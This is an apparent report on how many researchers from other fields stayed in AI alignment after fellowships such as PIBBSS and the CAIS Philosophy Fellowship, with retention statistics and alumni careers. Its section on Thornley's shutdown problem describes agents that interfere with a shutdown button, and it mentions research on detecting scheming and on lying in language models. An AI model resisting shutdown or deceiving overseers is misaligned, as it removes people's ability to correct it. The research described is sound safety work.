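# What became of researchers who entered AI alignment from other disciplines through fellowships

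## Which programs recruit from other fields, and what counts as staying

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people intend and preventing them from causing severe harm. It includes studying why trained models behave as they do and designing ways for people to oversee systems that may eventually outperform them. "AI safety" is a broader term that also covers policy and security, and many programs use it when they count their alumni.

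Since 2022, several programs have paid people from outside machine learning, including neuroscientists, physicists, philosophers and lawyers, to spend a few months on alignment or related questions about AI. It is hard to say how many of them stayed, because records are patchy and the answer depends on what counts as staying.

### Why look outside machine learning

The usual argument for recruiting from other fields is that their researchers have long studied intelligent and complex behaviour in brains, animals, markets and states, and that some of this knowledge should apply to machines. The best-known program built on this idea is the PIBBSS fellowship (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), whose parent organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt. In a review of their first summer, the PIBBSS organisers called the idea a bet. They were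 wary of interdisciplinary work for its own sake and warned that natural systems and AI designs may differ in ways that invalidate an analogy.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives grants to some researchers from other fields. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes work by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are applying the theory of rules and incentives to AI systems. Among other things, they are studying what an AI system should remember and what it should deliberately forget, a choice with no real equivalent for human agents. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of model it produces. These grants went to established academics, who did not have to leave their universities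 to get them.

PIBBSS found a weakness in this approach in its first year. Fellows who wanted to apply, say, evolutionary biology to the training of present-day models needed to know more machine learning than they did, and the organisers admitted that they had not taught them enough.

### How a fellowship works

A fellowship is a fixed term of research, typically three months, with a stipend and usually a mentor. In the first PIBBSS summer fellowship, in 2022, for example, 20 fellows worked with 14 mentors who had experience in alignment. The fellows first took part in a six-week reading group on AI risk, then had 12 weeks for a project, with $3,000 a month and help with travel and accommodation. The organisers also ran two retreats, weekly check-ins and a series of talks. Each project was meant to connect alignment to the discipline the fellow had trained in.

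The design has changed little. For its summer 2026 fellowship in London, PrincInt offered $4,000 a month and housing support. PIBBSS (2026) planned its first winter fellowship for about 20 researchers in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027, ending with a symposium where fellows present their work. The call for fellows is aimed at doctoral and postdoctoral researchers and lists fields from mathematics and ecology to linguistics and media studies.

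Other programs recruit from narrower groups. Iliad's *Announcing: Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship* describes a training course for people strong in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, which can lead to three months of mentored alignment research. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation in San Francisco, ran a fellowship from June to August 2026 for scholars of economics, law and international relations. CAIS did not require previous AI research and let fellows choose their own direction. Fellows had to produce an interim result, such as a draft to develop into an article later, and present it at a closing workshop. MATS, a much larger mentored program, by contrast takes people from any field.

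These programs do not all have the same goals for their fellows, so a single retention figure cannot show whether they all succeeded. CAIS offered academics "institutional space to pivot research agendas toward AI", which an economist could do by returning to her old department and writing about AI. PIBBSS hoped that its first cohort would produce useful research during the summer, and that afterwards some fellows would go on to alignment or governance research while others opened lines of exchange with their home fields.

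### Where fellows can end up

Retention is the share of a program's alumni who work on alignment at a stated later date, under a stated definition, and attrition is the share who no longer do. The table sorts an invented cohort of 20 by outcome two years after its fellowship.

| Outcome | What the person does now | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Has a full-time job doing it, at a nonprofit or on a company's safety team | 6 |
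| Founding an organisation | Runs a new group that does alignment research | 2 |
| Bridge | Keeps a position in the home field and carries people, methods or questions between it and alignment | 4 |
| Policy | Works on AI rules for a government or a think tank | 3 |
| Return to the home field | Does research unconnected with AI risk | 2 |
| Capabilities work | Works mainly on making AI systems more able | 1 |
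| Untraced | Nobody at the program knows | 2 |

"Bridge" is the least familiar of these. PIBBSS mentions a fellow from its 2022 cohort who was organising a workshop on AI risk at an artificial life conference, and three who were writing an introduction to the subject for physicists and biologists. A list of employers can easily miss this kind of work.

Most disagreements about who has stayed come from confusing what a person works on with who employs them. A philosophy professor who returns to her department and writes about AI risk counts as staying by her work but not by her employer. A count of people at "AI organisations" would include an engineer who joins a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind) to make its models more capable, although he does no alignment research.

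In the invented cohort, the share who stayed depends heavily on the definition of staying. If staying means doing alignment research full time, founders included, 8 of 20 stayed, or 40%. If it means doing any work that bears on AI risk, whoever funds it, the bridges and policy people also count, and the figure rises to 15 of 20, or 75%. This second figure measures retention in AI safety in the broad sense. If the program also leaves its two untraced alumni out of the total, the 75% becomes 15 of 18, or 83%.

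Programs are often vague about what counts as staying. Laura Thomas-Walters audited 17 of them in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). One, BlueDot Impact, advertised that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" without defining an impactful role or giving the number of graduates it had counted. According to the Cape Town call, over 73 PIBBSS alumni have gone on to government, AI safety labs, academia and independent research. These categories don't show who still works on AI risk, since "academia" could include both a philosopher who writes about it and a biologist who no longer does anything related to it.

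Who counts as having stayed also depends on the date of the follow-up. Someone who takes a second fellowship straight after the first is still working on alignment, but may have no job in the field a year later.

### When some alumni do not answer

Most programs learn where their alumni are by asking them, and some never reply. Suppose a program has N alumni, of whom n answer the survey, and s of those who answer are retained. The figure that gets published is usually s/n. True retention, counting everyone, lies somewhere in this range:

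s/N ≤ true retention ≤ (s + N − n)/N

We know that s people stayed, but we don't know what happened to the N − n people who did not answer. If all of them left, retention is s/N, and if all of them stayed, it is (s + N − n)/N. The width of this range equals the share of people who did not respond. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) gives the general version of this rule for election polls.

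With 100 alumni, 50 answers and 40 people retained, the program would report 80%. The truth could be anything from 40% to 90%.

Unlike ordinary sampling error, the uncertainty from missing answers does not shrink by itself as a survey gets bigger. If 500 of 1,000 alumni answer and 400 of those were retained, the range is exactly the same.

Dominitz and Manski also show that the middle of the range is the safest choice for someone who must give a single number and knows nothing about the people who did not respond. Here the middle is 65%, which can be off by at most 25 percentage points, compared with 40 for the headline figure of 80%.

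Defending the 80% requires assuming that whether people answer is unrelated to whether they stayed. Statisticians call such data "missing at random". Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that this assumption is rarely believable outside an ideal randomised experiment. It looks doubtful for alumni surveys in particular, because someone who went back to chemistry and lost touch has less reason to fill in the form. *Where do MATS alumni go?* (MATS, 2026), an analysis of a 2025 survey, warns that respondents were heavily skewed toward engaged and successful alumni.

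A milder assumption is that people who did not answer are no more likely to have stayed than people who did answer. That seems reasonable for surveys of this sort, and it lowers the top of the range to s/n. In the example, retention would then lie between 40% and the published figure of 80%.

(Correction to the paragraph above: its second sentence should read "That seems reasonable for surveys of this kind, and it brings the top of the range down to s/n.")

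Manski recalls that the statistician William Cochran, who helped propose a similar worst-case method in 1954, later judged ranges like these too wide to be useful. A fellowship can narrow the range more easily than a pollster can, because it has a list of names and can look people up. In a cohort of 20, each extra person found narrows the range by five percentage points. But such searches can miss many alumni. For *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Christopher Clay gathered 647 profiles from nine fellowships. He estimated that they covered a third to a half of all alumni, because he could find only those who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn.

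Readers need the response rate, n/N, to work out the range, and they often don't have it. Thomas-Walters audited 17 programs and found two that published their response rate.

### What a complete count would still leave out

Even if all 20 alumni reply truthfully and 15 of them work on AI safety, we still do not know what the program changed. Its counterfactual effect is the difference between what its alumni did and what they would have done without it. If 12 of the 15 would have entered the field anyway, the program added three people. Another program might keep only eight, but if just one of those would have entered the field without it, it added seven people, a larger effect despite its lower retention.

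People from distant fields may be closer to the second case. PIBBSS's organisers believed the programme had made a significant difference to 12 of its 20 fellows in 2022, since many had known little or nothing about AI risk beforehand. They had no comparison group, however, and even a newcomer who applies for an alignment fellowship has already shown some interest.

Thomas-Walters adds that a placement makes the field bigger only if the job would not otherwise have gone to someone equally good. This condition counts against programs that fill sought-after posts. It hardly applies to bridges, such as a philosopher who turns half her research toward AI risk, because she takes nobody's place in an alignment organisation.

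Thomas-Walters proposes comparing the fellows who were only just accepted with the applicants who only just missed out, by checking who works full time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. The two groups should be much alike, so a gap between them would be some evidence of the program's effect. None of the 17 programs had published data on this or any other comparison group. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the program's main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers quickly, and that it does not aim to be the sole reason they are hired. Thomas-Walters answered that the same comparison can measure speed, as time to a first job. Another reader objected that a program may exist mainly for its best three participants, whom a borderline comparison would leave out.

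Small cohorts are a harder problem. If 15 of 20 fellows stayed in the field and 10 of 20 applicants who narrowly missed selection entered it anyway, the difference could plausibly be due to chance. Thomas-Walters therefore suggests pooling applicants from several programs, but the programs would first have to agree on what counts as working in AI safety.

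## The PIBBSS fellowship: its cohorts and where their members went

PIBBSS has run its fellowship every summer since 2022. Its organisers published reviews of the first three rounds, which had 20, 18 and 12 fellows. The reviews describe the fellows' research in detail but mention few of the jobs they took afterwards. Most of the evidence on careers is the organisers' own judgement, formed within about a year of each summer.

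### 2022: mostly newcomers to AI risk

PIBBSS had 121 applicants for its first round. It gave about 60 a work task and interviewed about 40, and 20 took up a place. About five of the 20 were philosophers, and about four each came from neuroscience and cognitive science and from physics and complex systems. There were also about three biologists, two economists, a chemist and a computational social scientist. The organisers had also wanted scholars of law and political theory, but thought they had done badly at attracting them.

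Six of the fellows had almost no prior exposure to AI risk. Ten more had heard of it but had not encountered the technical discussions, and only four knew something about the technical side.

After the summer, the organisers estimated that the program had made a significant difference to 12 fellows, that 11 to 15 had gained significant exposure to AI risk and alignment, and that 6 to 10 had made interesting progress on promising research. None of these estimates measures retention, since a fellow could count in all three and still return to her previous field after the summer.

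Outsiders could not easily check the research estimate and had to rely largely on the organisers' word. A reader commenting on the review asked why the organisers had not linked to the projects they praised. The organisers replied that some teams had posted their work, but others had sent it to journals or conferences, were still working on it, or had only meant to inform their mentor's own research. The mentors were slightly more independent judges. Ten of the 14 answered a survey, and eight of them thought the fellowship had been at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done.

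One worry before the program began was that people from such distant fields would be much less likely to commit to alignment for the long term. The organisers had not seen this confirmed, but said it was "largely too early to tell". They knew of fellows who had changed their research direction or career, taken jobs, or begun helping to build the alignment community, but they gave no numbers.

Even with numbers, it would be hard to say who had stayed in alignment, because about half of the projects dealt with conceptual questions much like those philosophers and physicists already study for their own reasons, such as what makes something an agent or how complex systems adapt. The organisers described their influence on these fellows as a gentle pressure toward the versions of the questions that matter for alignment. After the fellowship, a philosopher of agency may stay in the same department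 and write slightly different papers.

At least one project from 2022 was still producing results two years later. In an appeal for funds, PIBBSS lists a paper by Sandbrink and colleagues that began in the first fellowship and was published in 2024 at CogSci, a cognitive science conference. The paper is about whether reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, can model how people learn as they grow up. Its result belongs at least as much to cognitive science as to alignment.

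PIBBSS could still learn more from this first cohort by comparing it with the applicants it rejected after an interview, the kind of comparison group that Thomas-Walters recommends. About 20 people were interviewed and did not become fellows, though some of them may have turned down an offer.

### 2023: "lasting commitment"

Fellows with little research experience had found the first summer harder, and the organisers planned to accept fewer of them. Nora and Dusan (2024), who ran the second cohort, estimated that its 18 fellows had on average about three more years of research experience than those of 2022. The typical fellow was now finishing a doctorate or working as a postdoc.

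The program also became more demanding. The whole cohort spent six weeks in a shared office in Prague, and each fellow had to submit three progress reports. At the end they presented their work at a symposium, which drew about 170 visitors.

Most of the projects drew on the study of brains, evolution, dynamical systems or philosophy. Matthew Lutz, who had studied how army ants behave as a group, ran experiments on what a collective of language models might do that a single, more powerful model would not. Nischal Mainali studied language models with methods that neuroscientists use to describe the activity of many neurons at once. Ninell Oldenburg built simulated agents that work out a community's rules by watching who follows them and who breaks them. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wrote about using liability law to make AI developers pay for the risks they create.

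Nora and Dusan were "positively surprised by the degree of lasting commitment to work on AI risk". They also believed the program had done better than in 2022 at bringing in people who would not otherwise have entered AI risk research.

"Lasting" can only mean less than nine months here, because the two organisers based their review on an internal report from September 2023, the month the fellowship ended, and published it before the next round began in June 2024.

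The organisers did not count the committed fellows either. They listed things that some had gone on to do:

- publishing work relevant to AI risk
- teaching university courses on AI safety
- joining another program, such as the Astra fellowship
- joining an AI safety organisation, such as Apart or the Transformative Futures Institute
- becoming a PIBBSS affiliate, an established researcher whom PIBBSS supports for six months or more

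Some of these outcomes are better evidence than others that a fellow stayed in the field. A job at Apart means an outside organisation chose to hire the person, and a scholar who teaches a course on AI safety has taken the subject back to her university. Joining Astra is weaker evidence because it is another fellowship. An affiliate is still in the field, but is funded by PIBBSS itself.

Not all 18 were newcomers. Guillaume Corlouer, whom PIBBSS had thanked for helping with the 2022 program, became a fellow in 2023. In 2024 he completed a study of lying in language models as part of the first group of affiliates. He stayed, but the fellowship can't be credited with bringing him in because he was already involved before it began.

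The fellows' comments suggest what might keep people in the field. One reported serious research collaborations with five people they would not otherwise have worked with, and about 30 new contacts they would feel comfortable asking about research. Another became more confident about working in alignment after doing it full time. A third learned that methods from computational neuroscience do not carry over neatly to AI models, and that some may not be useful there at all. The organisers picked these comments from a final survey and left out the names, so readers cannot look up what the three fellows did next.

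A count of who stayed could also miss what the organisers care about most. After 2022 they suspected that much of the program's value might come from a few exceptional people. In 2023 the alignment researcher Abram Demski gave one fellow, Martín Soto, a 20% chance of clearly surpassing everyone else in the field. Soto had worked on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. If Demski is right, whether eight or twelve of the other fellows stayed would make little difference to the program's value.

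### 2024: six outcomes the organisers chose

In 2024 the fellowship moved to London, where fellows spent the full three months in an office shared with other AI safety researchers. PIBBSS lists 12 projects from that summer and reports that the fellows were again more senior. One fellow participated part-time. Another, the journalist Shaun Raviv, was preparing to write about AI safety. He might count as having stayed in the field under a broad definition, but not as an alignment researcher.

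The organisers chose six outcomes to highlight. The table separates what each fellow produced from what the organisers reported about the fellow's next step.

| Fellow | Work during the fellowship | Next step reported |
|---|---|---|
| Agustín Martínez Suñé | Combined automated planning with language models to give AI agents measurable safety guarantees | Offer of a postdoc; began setting up an AI safety scholarship program for Argentina |
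| Aron Vallinder | Studied how cooperation evolves among language models | None |
| Euan McLean | Proposed experiments to look for consciousness in language models | None |
| Magdalena Wache | Worked out a mathematical account of cause and effect between coarse and detailed descriptions of a system | None |
| Matthew Clarke | Studied which features inside a language model occur together | Move from biomedical research to AI safety |
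| Yevgeny Liokumovich | Extended a formula in the statistical theory of learning | Further collaboration; possibly supervising doctoral students in AI safety |

The organisers reported a next step for three of the 12 fellows in the cohort, all of them among the six. They added that "several" fellows had found ways to continue their research at universities or research organisations, but did not say how many or which.

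For the other three, the success they reported is the research itself. Vallinder, for example, studied indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have a reputation for helping others, and a conference accepted a short version of the work. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* lists him among the fellows on a track the foundation supports. The PIBBSS organisers remarked that the project fitted the path he was already on, so the fellowship may have been a good use of a summer without changing his career.

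Clarke made the clearest change of field. He worked on sparse autoencoders, which break down a language model's internal activity into many simpler "features". He found that some features occur together far more often than others, which makes them harder to study one at a time. The organisers thought his move had high counterfactual value but did not name an employer.

Liokumovich kept his job as an assistant professor of mathematics at the University of Toronto. During the fellowship he applied his specialism, geometric analysis, to singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. He derived terms that come after the leading ones in a central formula of the theory, which describes a model's "free energy", a score that combines how well the model fits the data with how complex it is.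 The organisers believed that he might not have taken up this work without the fellowship.

Martínez Suñé is one of the few fellows whose plans can be compared with what happened later. The 2024 review mentions that he had an informal offer of a postdoc at a top university. By February 2026, Principles of Intelligence listed him as a postdoctoral research associate at Oxford. He said the fellowship played a key role in his move from a doctorate in computer science into AI safety research.

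In the review, the organisers also listed more structured support after the fellowship among the improvements suggested by fellows' and mentors' feedback, and they planned to provide it in 2025. They offered funders a full version of the report, which may contain more about where fellows went.

### 2025 and 2026, and the figure of 73

The public record is much thinner for the next two summers. Before the 2025 round, PIBBSS planned to give up to six places to researchers working on cooperation among AI systems. Its funding appeal budgeted for 20 fellows, or ten if money was short. Money does not seem to have been very short, since Open Philanthropy recommended three grants worth $1,686,290 for the fellowship in April 2025, according to Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025). None of these documents gives the number of people who came.

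The size of the summer 2026 cohort is missing too. Principles of Intelligence advertised the round without saying how many places it had. Those fellows finished only in September 2026, so even a complete list of their jobs would tell us little yet about who will stay in alignment. Better information may come later, because in early 2026 the organization advertised for a research manager whose duties included evaluating that year's fellowship.

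The organisation does publish a total. In February 2026 its front page put the number of alumni "placed in government, AI safety labs, and universities" at 73. The Cape Town call, which PIBBSS (2026) published that summer, repeats the figure as "over 73" and adds independent research to the destinations.

It is natural to read this as 73 successes out of some larger number, but the larger number is hard to find. The first three cohorts add up to 50 people. PIBBSS gave the same total in its call for the 2025 round, where it counted "around 50 researchers" who had received support for a three-month fellowship. By February 2026 only one more summer cohort had finished, that of 2025. If 73 fellows had found places, the share depends entirely on how big that cohort was:

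| Fellows in 2025 | All fellows, 2022 to 2025 | Share placed, if 73 were |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70 | 104% |
| 23 | 73 | 100% |
| 30 | 80 | 91% |
| 40 | 90 | 81% |

The front page describes a summer cohort as about 20 people. If the 2025 cohort had exactly 20, PIBBSS would have placed more fellows than had ever taken part. If it had 23, PIBBSS would have placed every fellow, including the journalist and anyone who left research altogether. Only a 2025 cohort twice the usual size would bring the success rate down to 81%, which would still be very high.

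The total of 73 may include people from the organisation's other programs. PIBBSS had six affiliates at the time of its funding appeal, and it seems to count affiliates as alumni, because the appeal lists the founding of Simplex, a research organisation an affiliate started, among its alumni's successes. Seventy fellows and six affiliates make 76, but some people, such as Corlouer, were both, so the combined number would be a little lower and very close to 73.

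The 73 are therefore most likely everyone who had taken part, or nearly everyone. But Principles of Intelligence also runs a six-week residency for mathematicians and physicists with Iliad. If it counts the residents as alumni too, the total could be well above 73, and some alumni could have gone unplaced. The organisation could clear this up by publishing its total number of alumni and defining "placed".

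If 73 is a headcount, being "placed" means very little. Most fellows are doctoral students or postdocs, so they already have a university position when they apply. Since independent research also counts, almost any working researcher would seem to qualify, except perhaps one in an ordinary company. The figure of 73 is therefore no evidence that PIBBSS kept a large share of its fellows in the field, though it may have done so.

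The lists of employers in PIBBSS's calls for applicants have a similar weakness. In its 2025 call, PIBBSS mentioned Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apart. By 2026 it had added Oxford, Harvard and Google. Some fellows evidently reached well-known institutions, but the list would be true even if only one had gone to each. Many jobs at Google also have nothing to do with safety.

### Fellows whose later work is public

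Individual careers are more informative, though there are few of them. The table gives the latest position the organisation names for fellows whose cohort is known. A position dated 2024 may have ended long ago.

| Fellow and cohort | Background | Latest position named | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Herrmann, 2022 | Philosophy | Assistant professor of philosophy, University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill | February 2026 |
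| Eleni Angelou, 2023 | Worked on the philosophy of science during the fellowship | Winter fellow, Centre for the Governance of AI | February 2026 |
| Gabriel Weil, 2023 | Law | Assistant professor, Touro University Law Center, and non-resident senior fellow, Institute for Law & AI | February 2026 |
| Guillaume Corlouer, 2023 | Not given | PIBBSS affiliate | 2024 |
| Agustín Martínez Suñé, 2024 | Computer science | Postdoctoral research associate, University of Oxford | February 2026 |
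| Matthew Clarke, 2024 | Biomedical research | In AI safety, employer not named | Soon after the fellowship |
| Yevgeny Liokumovich, 2024 | Mathematics | Assistant professor, University of Toronto | Soon after the fellowship |
| 24 other fellows from 2023 and 2024 | Various | None in the reviews or on the front page | – |

The front page also features two former fellows without giving their year. Jan Kirchner moved from neuroscience to alignment and is a researcher at Anthropic. Joel Christoph, an economics doctoral student, founded the organisation 10Billion.org and credits the fellowship with helping him produce policy-relevant work.

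These people can't be assumed to be typical. Most of them appear on the front page because they praised the program, and the organisation had good reason to choose people with impressive jobs. PIBBSS has not said in these sources where the 24 others are, and many of them may well be working on AI safety.

Under the formula from the previous section, this evidence allows a wide range of retention rates. The 2023 and 2024 cohorts had 30 fellows between them. The front page lists positions connected with AI risk for three of them, Angelou, Weil and Martínez Suñé, as of February 2026. Retention in the broad sense would be 10% (3 of 30) if everyone else had left the field by then, and 100% if everyone else had stayed. Assuming that Corlouer, Clarke and Liokumovich were also still working on AI risk raises the minimum only to 20%.

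PIBBSS could narrow that range quickly by checking 30 public profiles, since its reviews name every fellow from both years.

Only a few of the seven named fellows left their discipline in the ordinary sense. Herrmann is still in a philosophy department, Weil in a law school and Liokumovich in a mathematics department. All three would count as having returned to their home field if fellows were classified by employer, but the organisation presents each of them as a success for AI safety.

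### Bridges back to the home fields

Herrmann, who stayed in philosophy, writes in his testimonial for the front page that the relationships and experiences of 2022 still influence how he thinks about his work. He also says that connecting academic philosophy with AI safety research is a large part of how he tries to have an effect. This is his own account, and he gives no examples of what the connection has produced, but he wrote it years after his fellowship, much later than the organisers wrote their reviews.

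PIBBSS reported in its funding appeal that Liokumovich hoped to supervise graduate students and postdocs on the same line of research. This could add several researchers to AI alignment even if he never joins the field full time. Neither the appeal nor the 2024 review names a student who has started.

Principles of Intelligence has since advertised two-year postdoctoral positions for 2026 with the Fields Institute, a mathematics research centre in Toronto, on the mathematics needed to understand what happens inside AI models. The salary was 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year. These posts would let mathematicians try working on AI safety for two years, rather than a summer, without leaving mathematics.

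Some fellows tried to reach a whole field at once. One 2022 fellow, for example, was organising a workshop for the 2023 conference on artificial life (ALife). Researchers in that field build programs, robots or chemical systems that behave in lifelike ways, so they have long dealt with systems that evolve and act in ways their makers did not plan. The PIBBSS organisers expected some of this knowledge to be useful for alignment and thought some of the researchers might take an interest.

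PIBBSS helped organise the workshop, and one of the fellowship's alumni helped lead it. Nora and Dusan reported that it led to "a host of promising connections of people and ideas". They did not say how many people came or whether any ALife researcher went on to work on AI risk, and it is unknown whether the workshop changed the ALife community. But at least one former fellow was still working on AI risk about a year after the first program, and was doing so within another research community.

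PIBBSS also held events, and some of these may have recruited people who would never have applied for a fellowship. Fernando Rosas, who studies complex systems and has published more than 125 journal articles, had looked at AI from a distance and seen mostly engineers building bigger models and vague talk about policy. He did not know how to begin the work he wanted to do. He says this changed when he went to a PIBBSS retreat in March 2024. He became an affiliate that year, and the organisation's funding appeal still listed him as a lecturer at the University of Sussex and a research fellow at Imperial College London and Oxford.

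## The Center for AI Safety's Philosophy Fellowship: academics who kept their discipline

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran a fellowship only for philosophers, which brought twelve of them to San Francisco for seven months in 2023. Some, like Daniel Herrmann after his PIBBSS summer, stayed in philosophy. At least eight of the twelve have since held university posts or continued their doctorates, and most of those eight still work on AI.

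### Twelve philosophers and "eighteen original papers"

*Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) invited doctoral students and postdocs to work on conceptual problems from January to August 2023. CAIS offered a $60,000 grant, student fees and help with housing. In replies below the announcement, the organisers said the work was full time, so fellows would have to do any unrelated research in their free time. Four of the twelve fellows were already professors, making the cohort more senior than the announcement suggests.

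The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wanted philosophers because, according to its *About Us* page, the field's concepts were "still nebulous, imprecise, and ill-defined". One example is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all seek certain means, such as power. Many arguments that AI could be catastrophic rely on this idea. Dmitri Gallow spent his fellowship using decision theory to examine whether the idea is true.

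Two other fellows studied what happens if an AI system follows strict moral rules. Barrington (2023) argued in *Absolutist AI* that training systems never to take certain actions, however much good those actions might do, could in principle help with many safety problems. William D'Alessandro examined the dangers of aligning AI with standard forms of deontology, the family of moral theories based on duties and prohibitions.

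CAIS hoped that such work would guide technical researchers and draw other academic philosophers into the subject. Guest speakers included the philosophers Peter Railton and Hilary Greaves and the technical researchers Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah of DeepMind. Halfway through, the fellows posted drafts under the title *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables* on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, and asked for feedback.

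Open Philanthropy recommended the $1,433,000 grant that funded the fellowship. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* dates the award to February 2023, after the fellowship had begun. The grant also paid for a workshop on adversarial robustness (how well models withstand inputs designed to make them fail) and prizes for competitions at a machine learning conference. Neither funder says how much went to the fellowship, but the grant provided at most about $119,000 per fellow.

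According to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*, the fellows had produced "eighteen original papers, soon to be published". By December, the center's newsletter *AISN #28* (2023) put the number at 21. The program's news list names 13 papers, of which four had appeared in journals by October 2023 and nine were drafts.

Simon Goldstein wrote or co-wrote five of the 13 papers, while the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) lists none in its profile of Harry Lloyd. Some of the papers did not deal with safety in the usual sense. Four fellows co-wrote an argument that language models cannot replace human participants in research, which matters mainly to psychologists. CAIS also counted work on the moral status of AI agents, meaning whether people could owe them anything for their own sake.

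### Where the twelve went

The positions in the table's second column come mostly from CAIS's profiles of its fellows. The later positions come from universities, research groups and the fellows' own pages.

| Fellow | Post around the start of the fellowship | Latest post traced | Work on AI since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon Goldstein | Associate professor, Australian Catholic University | Associate professor, University of Hong Kong | AI risk, rights and governance; published in 2025 |
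| Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini | Assistant professor, Rutgers University–Newark | The same department | Co-wrote a review of AI safety, 2025 |
| Nathaniel Sharadin | Assistant professor, University of Hong Kong | The same post | Alignment and how to identify what AI systems can do |
| Elliott Thornley | Postdoc, University of Oxford | Postdoctoral associate, MIT | Training safer agents; posting in July 2026 |
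| Robert Long | New PhD, New York University | Co-founder of an organisation that evaluates AI systems | AI consciousness and welfare |
| William D'Alessandro | Postdoc, Munich | Assistant professor, William & Mary | Co-wrote a review of AI safety, 2025 |
| Nicholas Laskowski | Assistant professor, California State University, Long Beach | Assistant professor, University of Maryland | Some projects, alongside moral and social philosophy |
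| Jacqueline Harding | Doctoral student, Stanford | The same, due to finish in 2026 | Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models |
| Frank Hong | New PhD, University of Southern California | Postdoc, University of Hong Kong | Member of a university AI lab |
| Dmitri Gallow | Senior research fellow, Australian Catholic University | Not traced | Interest in AI and rational choice |
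| Mitchell Barrington | Doctoral student, University of Michigan | Not traced | Not traced |
| Harry Lloyd | Doctoral student, Yale | Not traced | A paper on AI and biological risk, with two other fellows |

Of the nine fellows traced, only Long has a main post at an organisation devoted to AI. That is 1 of the full cohort of 12, or 8%. If the three untraced fellows, Gallow, Barrington and Lloyd, all have such posts, the figure would be 4 of 12, or 33%.

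Judged by research topic, at least 9 of the 12 fellows (75%) stayed with AI, and possibly all 12 did. All nine traced fellows have done some work on AI since the program or hold a post that involves it.

The 75% includes some weak cases. Only a third of the cohort (Goldstein, Kirk-Giannini, D'Alessandro and Thornley) has a dated publication or post on AI risk or safety from 2025 or later. Long and Harding describe AI as their main subject, but Long works on whether AI systems might be conscious and have interests of their own, not on how to stop them harming people. Sharadin's and Hong's biographies at Hong Kong still list them as current CAIS fellows, so at least part of the text probably dates from around 2023.

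Of the fellows, Laskowski has come closest to returning to philosophy outside AI. His main field is metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true, and MINT Lab's *Nick Laskowski* describes him as working "primarily in Moral and Social Philosophy". (MINT, at the Australian National University, studies the ethics of AI and has four of the twelve fellows as affiliates.) But after the fellowship he took up whether a machine could have a moral conscience, and his *Curriculum Vitae* (Laskowski, 2026) still lists an association with CAIS. No fellow is known to have given up AI completely, though Barrington or Lloyd may have.

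### Thornley: from future generations to training agents

Thornley's research changed more clearly than anyone else's. His 2021 to 2023 publications, listed on his University of Oxford page, are mostly about population ethics, including whether it is good to create happy people. After the fellowship, he wrote on the forum LessWrong, where he posts as EJT, that his work so far had mostly been about future generations and that "going forward, it will mostly be about AI".

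Thornley chose to work on how to build an AI system that people can always switch off. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) sets three requirements: the agent must shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, must not try to prevent or cause the button press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. He proved three theorems showing that agents which meet some innocent-looking conditions will often interfere with the button, even when they have to give something up to do so. An agent that cares about finishing a task has a reason to keep the button unpressed, and one that would rather be off has a reason to get it pressed.

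His proposed solution is to train agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent may prefer making ten paperclips in an hour to making five in an hour. But it has no preference between running for one hour and running for two, so it should have little reason to spend resources on changing when it is shut down. In his profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, Thornley calls the wider project "constructive decision theory", which uses decision theory to design agents as well as to judge their choices.

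Thornley has since moved toward machine learning. In July 2026 he posted about a way to make AI systems generalise better after two common methods of training on people's preferences. By then he held a position at MIT and said he worked on alignment and also did ethics.

He has also taken on students in the subject. For spring 2025 he offered to supervise people through FIG, a part-time research program of 5 to 10 hours a week. His suggested topics included how to detect an AI system that is scheming and whether training agents to be impatient would keep them under control. Because the program is part-time, a philosophy student can try alignment research without leaving a degree course. FIG's call for applicants doesn't show how many people he supervised or what they did next.

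### A journal issue and a group in Hong Kong

Kirk-Giannini kept his job at Rutgers and worked on making AI safety a normal subject for philosophers to publish on. He and Dan Hendrycks, the founder of CAIS, edited a special issue on AI safety for *Philosophical Studies*, a leading journal. It received more than 30 papers, more than twice the number of fellows in the program. Some may have come from people already in the field, but the issue also gave philosophers who had never written on AI safety a respected place to submit a paper.

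Kirk-Giannini and D'Alessandro later wrote a survey for *Philosophy Compass*, "Artificial Intelligence" (2025), which reviews the main approaches to safety, including interpretability and ways of supervising systems more capable than their designers. Students who have never read a machine learning paper could follow it.

Three of the twelve fellows ended up at the same university in Hong Kong. Sharadin already taught there, Hong was due to start a postdoc there when CAIS wrote his profile, and Goldstein arrived in January 2024. Leiter Reports' *Goldstein from Dianoia/ACU to Hong Kong* (2023) noted that the Australian institute he was leaving was about to close, so he would probably have had to move anyway, but it already listed AI safety as one of his three specialities.

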